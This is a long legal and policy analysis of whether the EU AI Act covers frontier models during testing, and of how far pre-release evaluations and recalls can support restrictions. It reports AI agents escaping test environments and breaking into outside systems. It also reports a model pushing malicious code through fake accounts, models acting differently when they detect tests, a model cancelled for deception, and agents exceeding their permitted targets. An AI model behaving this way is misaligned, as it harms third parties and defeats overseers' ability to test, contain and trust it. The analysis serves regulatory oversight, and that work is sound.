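The AI Office's choice of models matters less if its powers begin too late. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to those models at the time. The answer depends on two research exemptions, when a provider's duties begin, and how the Act treats a model that a company keeps for its own use.

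### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and brought them into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) covers a model that a university builds only to study how language models store facts, for as long as the model exists. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model in the running example means to sell it, so the company can rely only on Article 2(8), and that exemption ends at launch, if not earlier.

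The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, borrows a distinction from the EU's main law on chemicals. Under that law, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product development may take place in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would count as scientific research, but making a commercial model more capable would not. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since some physics experiments are enormous. Controlled conditions seem a more useful test here, because a model that has left its test environment is not under control.

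The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool, and does not fit a model's accidental escape well. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that knowingly gives an agent live internet access during an evaluation.

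### When the duties begin

One reading of the Act is that a provider has no duties for a model until it places the model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defends this reading, saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, relaying a Euronews article).

虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, reaches a similar result by combining three definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU. Before launch, then, there is legally no general-purpose model and no provider with duties. Recital 97 also supports this reading, as it provides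 that the duties should apply once the model is on the market.

The European Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This follows the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, under which a model's life cycle begins with that run. The guidelines do not bind a court, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

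The text of the Act gives some support to the Commission's position. Under Article 52, the duty to notify can arise before training ends, and the company in the example must do so nine months before launch. If the Act did not apply at all before launch, this part of Article 52 would have no purpose. Article 55 also covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market.

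Supporters of the market reading answer that a specific duty to notify can exist alongside a general exemption for everything else a company does in its laboratory. They add that the evaluation duty can mean that a company must have finished its tests by the time it launches the model. On that view, a company that releases an untested model breaches Article 55 on launch day, but the AI Office has no authority over the laboratory before then.

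This intermediate position probably fits the text best, because it gives every provision some effect and is consistent with the wording of Article 2(8). But it does not address damage a model causes before launch, and under it the rules never apply to a model the company decides not to release.

The Commission also seems to apply the rules more narrowly than its statement about the life cycle suggests. A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and then affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

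Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, also thinks the Commission has the powers it needs. But the list of powers he gave Soares ends with restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", which leaves the disputed point open. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as "product legislation", built around when a product reaches the market or enters service.

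### Why a model's relatives matter

The dispute may matter less if an earlier version of the unreleased model is already on sale. The Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so a newer version from the same run is part of a marketed model even before its release, and Article 2(8) would no longer exempt tests on it.

Suppose that an unreleased version escaped from a test in July 2026. On the Commission's approach, the provider's position would depend on when an earlier version from the same run first went on the EU market:

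| First release of a version from the same run | Does the unreleased version belong to a marketed model? | Did the provider have to comply with Article 55 in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Yes | No, it has until 2 August 2027 |
| November 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| None | No | Only on the life-cycle reading |

A provider could therefore fall outside the duties because its model is very new or fairly old. A court might also reject the Commission's approach and treat a heavily retrained version as a separate model. Outsiders usually cannot tell which row applies, but the AI Office can ask. This may be one of the most useful questions to ask a company whose model has escaped.

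### Models that a company uses only itself

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A company may also keep its most capable model in-house permanently, for example to write code or help train the next model.

The Act does not name this practice, so Pistillo argues from several provisions. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, including those supplied "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent is an AI system because it combines a model with tools and permissions. So a company whose European staff use an unreleased agent in their daily work may already have placed the underlying model on the market.

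Under the same recital, the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission counts internal use as placing the model on the market if it fails either condition. Freshfields, a law firm, includes internal processes in its summary of the Commission's examples, alongside obvious cases such as cloud services and app stores.

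If the company in the example used its new model only to summarise staff meetings, the model would probably stay outside the rules. If the model screened job applicants in Paris, it would affect their rights, so the company would count as having placed it on the market. The same would probably be true if the company used the model to write the code that runs a paid chatbot. Using it to help train the company's next model is harder to classify. The company could call that research, while the Commission could argue that a model developer can't provide its product without such work.

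Pistillo's best argument is that, if internal use were excluded, the Act could apply to a company's internal tool built on a modest, specialised model but not to one built on its most powerful general-purpose model. That would be odd in a law that adds duties as capability rises. But the argument is weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the model, because it is then hard to say that the company has supplied it for use in the EU. Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

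Pistillo also accepts that the Act does not cover testing before any internal or external deployment. An argument based on internal use therefore applies to an escaped model only if the company had already been using it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act's scope just because it stays in-house, and raises this question about the OpenAI incident.

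### What happened in the summer of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Andrš quotes the company's technical report of 26 August as saying that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role", which suggests that other models also took part. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

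Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. 虎嗅网 mentions another during an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Commission would have to rely on the Act alone in that case.

It is less clear how much damage the intrusions did. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, but the accounts of its article do not describe the effects. 虎嗅网 calls the harm real and serious, and adds that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair it and did not publicly seek to hold the company responsible. A legal non-profit has since sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. At a minimum, the models gained access that their developers had no right to give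 them, so the risk is more than hypothetical, but this is not evidence of a catastrophe.

In May, in one of two earlier incidents at OpenAI, models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required OpenAI to report this and that OpenAI did not. If that is the Commission's considered view, it already thinks the reporting duty can apply to a model that escapes from a test.

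OpenAI did file a report about another incident from the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's agents spent two months on a disused German-language website, writing about 18,000 posts and passing messages to one another. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed the report. The filing does not show that OpenAI accepts the life-cycle reading, because a company can report an incident as a precaution or to keep a promise under the Code.

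### What the Commission has asked so far

Reports of the Commission's first steps differ, most likely because they refer to different rounds of requests. Some describe requests to more than 30 companies in August, and others describe requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

According to Mätzler, the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them publicly soon afterwards. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and summaries of training data. A smaller group of developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the smaller group left out some providers because the Commission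 had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission, it discussed loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. In opening remarks that day, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one of the topics was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

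The experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert about either company's models.

Virkkunen spoke again in Dublin on 14 October, saying that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were also the topics of the August requests, so she was probably referring to that earlier round. The same day, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. It wrote that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

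Given Bloomberg's later account, that report is more likely to concern a separate round of requests than to be a late discovery that both companies were among the August recipients. Stanciuc summarises the account as saying that the Commission sent both companies requests in October, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. These questions are much more specific than the August ones.

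On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the Act.

### What the Commission would have to prove

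The Commission can ask questions without settling the dispute over whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. To fine either company over the intrusions, it would have to show that the Act applied to the model and that the company intentionally or negligently breached a duty.

The hardest question is probably whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. A provider's duties begin when someone supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied it to anyone. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent has entered service. The Commission official relied on the escaped model's effect on the EU market, but "impact on the Union market" comes from the definition of systemic risk, which describes the kind of risk the Act addresses and does not determine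 when duties begin.

The Commission could reply that an agent inside another organisation's live systems is no longer part of a test, so Article 2(8) no longer exempts it. This is plausible, but even without the exemption, the Act covers a model only if one of the grounds in Article 2(1) applies, such as placing the model on the market.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that one of the models involved shared a pre-training run with a product on sale, or that staff in the EU were already using the model for work essential to the company's products. Either fact would give the Commission a ground that existed before the escape. It could then argue its case without the comparison with a virus, relying on facts that it can request from the companies.

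The Commission would then have to prove a breach. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An escape does not prove such a failure, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, not to guarantee the outcome. The Commission would have to show what a careful provider would have noticed or done. Gori compares this to EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will, and asks whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

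虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue. If OpenAI's records confirm this, the Commission could argue that the company had a warning roughly two months before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. The Commission would need separate evidence about what Anthropic knew.

The timing also makes it difficult to fine OpenAI. Its models broke into Hugging Face before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply. The duties had already applied for a year, but EU law does not allow a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission could try to avoid this problem by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment or an unfiled report.

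Both companies have signed the Code, whose rule on unacceptable risk also covers development. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the companies kept their commitments under it, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. This would be a sensible place to start, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act. If the Act did not apply to a model in testing, a company that broke a commitment about that model would probably damage its credibility with the AI Office but not risk a fine.

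Even if the rules apply to a model that is still being tested, not every remedy would be useful. The Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has. A measure to reduce the risk would fit better. Pandit mentions restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem.

### Waiting for harm and waiting for release

A demand for evidence of harm and a demand to leave research alone lead to different results in this case, though people often treat them as a single cautious position. They differ because the intrusions happened before any release of the main model involved in the OpenAI incident. The table assumes that the Commission can show a breach where it needs one.

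| | The rules apply only after release | The rules also apply during development |
|---|---|---|
| **The Commission must wait for harm** | It cannot act on the intrusion unless the company releases the model, and then only if earlier harm counts | It can act once the intrusion has happened |
| **Foreseeable risk is enough** | It can act when the company releases the model, with the intrusion as evidence | It can act before the intrusion, if it learns of the warning signs |

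Investigators can trace the intrusions to particular models, so people who object to restrictions based on speculation should have little objection to action taken afterward. People who think the law should not regulate laboratories would still object. The market reading can therefore block intervention even when a strict requirement to show harm has been met.

Penalising companies for alarming test results would discourage testing, which is a good reason to protect research. That reason is much weaker when a model escapes its test environment, because the people whose systems it enters have not agreed to take part in the research. The Commission can leave a company free to discover that its model is good at breaking into computers and still penalise it for testing the model in an environment that failed to contain it.

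The Commission cannot act before an intrusion if the AI Office learns of a laboratory's test only after an accident. Some American states have addressed this more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and 虎嗅网 notes that an Illinois law regulates development as well, although its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment. EU legislators could add a similar rule to the Act. Until they do, the Commission has to argue that the Act already contains such a rule, even though it centres on models placed on the market.

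## Whether tests before release can justify a restriction

The Commission needs evidence to restrict a model, even one the Act clearly covers. If the model has not hurt anyone yet, most of that evidence has to come from tests. To request that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A test produces only a score or a record of what the model did on some set of tasks. To get from that result to a substantiated concern, the Commission has to make three inferences: from the result to what the model can do, from what it can do to misuse or malfunction outside the test, and from such misuse or malfunction to harm at EU scale.

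### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The cheapest kind is a set of exam questions on a subject such as virology. Practical tasks are more realistic. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Trials with human novices, like the one described earlier, come closest to real misuse but cost the most.

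The Commission would usually want two other kinds of test. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's filters. Propensity tests measure whether a model does harmful things that nobody asked for, and they matter most for assessing the risk of losing control of the model.

Some tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than others. A model that breaks into a copy of real software has demonstrated the dangerous ability itself. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen, so testers use harmless substitutes and have to judge how well the skills carry over. Loss of control is even harder to test for, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether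 training has simply taught their models to game the benchmarks.

### From a score to an ability

Outside evaluators may underestimate what a model can do, because they often have little access, information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and may let them fine-tune it. With white-box access, they can inspect and change its internal states.

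Suppose the company's 400-billion-parameter model gives usable instructions for a dangerous procedure once in every 100,000 attempts. If users made 10 million attempts, it would give such instructions about 100 times. A black-box tester, who sees only the model's answers, would have about a 1% chance of seeing such instructions in 1,000 answers. A tester who can read the token probabilities can estimate how likely a particular answer is without the model having to produce it.

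The reliability of a test also depends on how much time evaluators have. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Rushed tests can also produce false alarms. But a model may change so much during a long test that the version evaluators test differs from the one the company releases.

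These limits weaken reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind could seriously help a novice make a pathogen. Suppose also that a thorough test catches 80% of the dangerous models and a hurried one catches 30%. Experts can check an alarming result by reviewing the instructions the model gave, so assume each test wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless models.

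| | Thorough test | Hurried test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous if the test finds a danger | 95% | 87% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if the test finds nothing | 2% | 7% |

A hurried test that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 7%, but one that finds a danger is nearly as convincing as a thorough test with the same result, provided the finding can be checked. If the hurried test wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, a positive result would raise the chance to only 40%.

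### From an ability to misuse or malfunction

In July 2026, a capability test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also produced evidence about how models would behave. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one capture-the-flag challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

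Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of them in 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the other models together were responsible for one in 79 runs (about 1%). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* identifies the other model involved as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which harms people through software that they or their suppliers rely on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

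With only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's rate is about 11% to 35%, and it applies only to this one challenge. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the challenge in simulation and built an evaluation with 100 varied scenarios. Each scenario gives a model a cybersecurity challenge and measures whether it will carry out a supply-chain attack on someone unconnected with the challenge. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other providers gave similar results.

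One defence Anthropic could raise if the Commission relied on this test is that the conditions were artificial. AISI says that they do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. This defence would be good for most models but is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic offers it only to invited organisations and without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Switching safeguards off for the test therefore changed less than it would have for a public product.

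The other defence is that the model thought the people were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way, but that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model in the replays that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for regulators too, because mistaking real people for simulated ones is part of what makes such a model dangerous.

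### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that detects a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

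A model's overall attack rate in tests could be much lower than its rate in the runs where it doesn't mention being tested. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 60% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 2% of runs overall. It then attacks in 5% of the runs where it doesn't mention a test, and that rate may better predict how it will behave on customers' work. Even 5% could be too low, because a model may detect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

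OpenAI built a test after its models broke into Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did so in the test, but its true rate may still be above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, a model that passes 300 independent trials in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300).

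Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI adds that the results should be read alongside the remaining failures and its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A provider that presents good behaviour in tests as evidence of safety should therefore also have to report how often the model seemed to notice it was being tested. Monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss, but it is imperfect too.

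### From misbehaviour to harm at EU scale

No laboratory test measures harm at EU scale, so the Commission would have to combine a test result with figures about how people use the model. Suppose a provider's EU customers give its agents 2 million long tasks a month. If one task in 10,000 leads to an attack on an outsider, and one attack in 100 succeeds, there are two successful attacks a month. The Commission could not use the 21% from AISI's test as the attack rate in this calculation, because few customers' tasks resemble a hacking challenge. It could ask the provider for usage figures, but it would have to estimate the attack rate on ordinary work.

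Two attacks a month could be a minor nuisance or a systemic risk, depending on which software they reach. Malicious code in an obscure program harms few people, but in a component used by thousands of companies it could spread through all their products. This is close to what the Act means by effects that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", so harm at EU scale is easier to argue for supply-chain attacks than for most misbehaviour. With pathogens, a single success could be enough to cause harm at that scale. A small manipulative effect on each of millions of people might also matter a great deal, but a trial with a few hundred volunteers might not detect it.

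### Whether outsiders can rely on a company's evidence

The Commission will usually start with the provider's risk assessment rather than tests of its own, and will have to judge how much that assessment proves.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. (A misaligned model does not reliably act as its developer intends.) The report gives four lines of evidence, each of which on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they would fail independently, but several could fail together if a model behaved well whenever it noticed a test. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

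In October 2026, the independent testing organisation METR published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as models become more capable.

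The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May about whether Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's agreement rested on other evidence, including its own tests. In a separate review of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) was more confident because the model had been in public use for several weeks without major incidents, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

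More access helps outside evaluators, but it does not settle every question. For a November review of automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

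The Commission could not request a restriction under point (b) just because a provider had failed to rule out a danger, since a gap in the evidence is not a substantiated concern. But the gap could be a good reason to test the model, and it could also be a sign of a breach of Article 55, which requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. Weak evidence from a provider therefore probably supports an investigation or a fine more easily than a request to reduce a specific risk.

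### A release that OpenAI cancelled after tests

Tests have already stopped at least one release, although the company made that decision, not a regulator. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

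OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6 Astra had done well weeks earlier on OpenAI's test of staying within its permitted target, scoring 0%, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

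Tests also changed the release of GPT-6 Astra itself, though less drastically. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company also slowed the release to add safety testing, started with a limited set of organisations and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers.

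The two results required different measures. A company can manage a dangerous ability by choosing who gets access to it, but a tendency to deceive would also affect trusted users, so limiting the release helps much less.

To stop GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI only had to decide that the model fell short of the company's own standard. The Commission would have found it hard to stop the model on the same grounds. It would have needed to know how often the model deceived people and how this could lead to harm at EU scale, and it would have faced the dispute about models still in testing.

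### Whether the AI Office can produce its own evidence

The AI Office can require up to white-box access to a model, which Charnock and colleagues consider suitable when a deployment decision depends on the test result. What the office mainly lacks is staff. In spring 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Next Web later counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. This may be a slightly different group, but there is no sign of rapid growth.

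As a rough estimate, suppose five people need 20 working days to test a model for one of the Code's four specified risks. Testing for all four would take 400 person-days. If 36 people each work 220 days a year and spend a third of that time on tests, they have 2,640 person-days, enough to test six or seven models a year. That might cover the most worrying releases, but not every major model from every large developer.

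Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to evaluate models on its behalf. This is probably the only way it could test several models at once in the near future. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work with the companies whose models they would be judging. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how to protect outsiders who work inside a developer. It suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to the developer, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. A provider has no right to veto what the Commission's experts report to the Commission, which would give them an advantage over METR's October reviewers.

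The AI Office would also need a secure place to run the tests. AISI specialises in this work, but its agents still reached real people. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then scanned around 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. If the Office tests models with their safeguards off, it needs enough staff to contain incidents and check past tests in the same way.

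### Which decisions the tests can support

A test that reveals a danger can justify a restriction if the Commission can defend each step of the argument from the test result to the harm. If testers got past the filter on the 400-billion-parameter model and experts confirmed that the model's instructions would help a novice make a pathogen, that should be enough to justify requiring a better filter or limiting access to vetted users, but not yet a recall.

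A result like the one for Mythos 5 would support limiting an agent's internet access and permissions, and running more tests on ordinary work. On its own, it would be weak grounds for a recall, because it came from one unusual task and the attack failed. The case for a recall would be much stronger if the same behaviour appeared in realistic tasks with the product's normal safeguards on.

A test that finds no problems gives the Commission no ground for restricting the model, but it does not prove that the model is safe. The AI Office could reasonably turn to other models if the test was thorough, but it should ask for more time or better access if the test was hurried.

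Test results may also conflict. If a provider's testers fail to get past a filter and the Office's testers succeed, the Office's result should normally prevail, because one working method is enough to show that the filter can fail. The provider could still argue that the method is too difficult for real attackers or has since been blocked.

Current tests are good enough to support restrictions based on a model's cyber capabilities and, with more judgement, its ability to help with pathogens. They are much weaker for manipulation and loss of control, where the Commission would probably need observed behaviour, such as an agent attacking outsiders during a test, before it could call its concern substantiated.

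## Whether a late restriction still works and what a mistaken one costs

Test results are often inconclusive, so the Commission will sometimes be wrong. It may leave a dangerous model on the market until a restriction no longer helps, or restrict a model that was safe enough. The harm from each error depends largely on who holds copies of the model and who relies on it.

### Switching off a hosted model

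Most leading models run on computers that their provider owns or rents, and customers reach them over the internet, so the provider can switch them off within hours. The clearest example comes from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to a small group of partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company began removing both models for all customers the same day.

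The order may have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the researchers' finding showed almost no added risk from Fable 5. This account comes from the company that lost sales, but the government's letter gave no details to compare it with.

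Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process, but it objected to the standard of evidence. No provider can rule out every narrow bypass of its safeguards, so a rule that one bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses partly by how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools allow. This would help the Commission avoid the same error of recalling a model over one narrow bypass.

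The US lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users had been without it for 19 days. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and it continued to do so after the recall ended.

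Recalling a model only prevents future use. An attacker who has already obtained working attack code from it keeps that code, and a rival who has trained a smaller model on its answers keeps the smaller model. A late recall therefore works better against gradual harm than against an attack that needs only one successful session.

### Products that depend on the model

Switching off a hosted model also disables every product that relies on it, unless the product's maker has a substitute ready. *Total Recall*, an analysis of the June order by the consultancy Forrester, judges that the order probably did little harm to businesses, because most had not yet built anything important on models that were only three days old. The reasoning is sound, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

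A recall also becomes more expensive while a regulator waits for evidence. Suppose 100 firms have built products on a model after a week and 10,000 after a year, and each would spend €20,000 to switch to another. The total switching cost rises from €2 million to €200 million. Forrester advises firms to test a fallback model in advance, partly because the law may forbid a supplier to warn them. The Commission could reduce the cost by giving notice, if it were safe to wait.

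Restoring access also takes longer for customers further along the supply chain. *Redeploying Fable 5* promised direct customers access on 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer.

A recall is harder when a business customer runs its own licensed copy of a model, because the provider has to rely on its contract to make the customer stop. If the customer has retrained the model so heavily that it counts as a provider itself, the Commission would probably have to send it a separate request.

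### Open-weight models after release

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can take down the official files and stop issuing updates, but it cannot delete their copies. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

Size limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and running the model requires a server with many specialised chips. Taking such a model off popular hosting services would deter casual users, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

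The Commission can also achieve only so much by restricting closed models, because an open-weight model with similar abilities usually follows within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major model's weights became public with the release date of the first closed model that had the same score on a common index. Several flagship open-weight models were about two to six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind.

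Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability seems to be larger. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

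The table shows how long an ability could stay scarce if the Commission had a closed model withdrawn but did nothing about the open models that followed.

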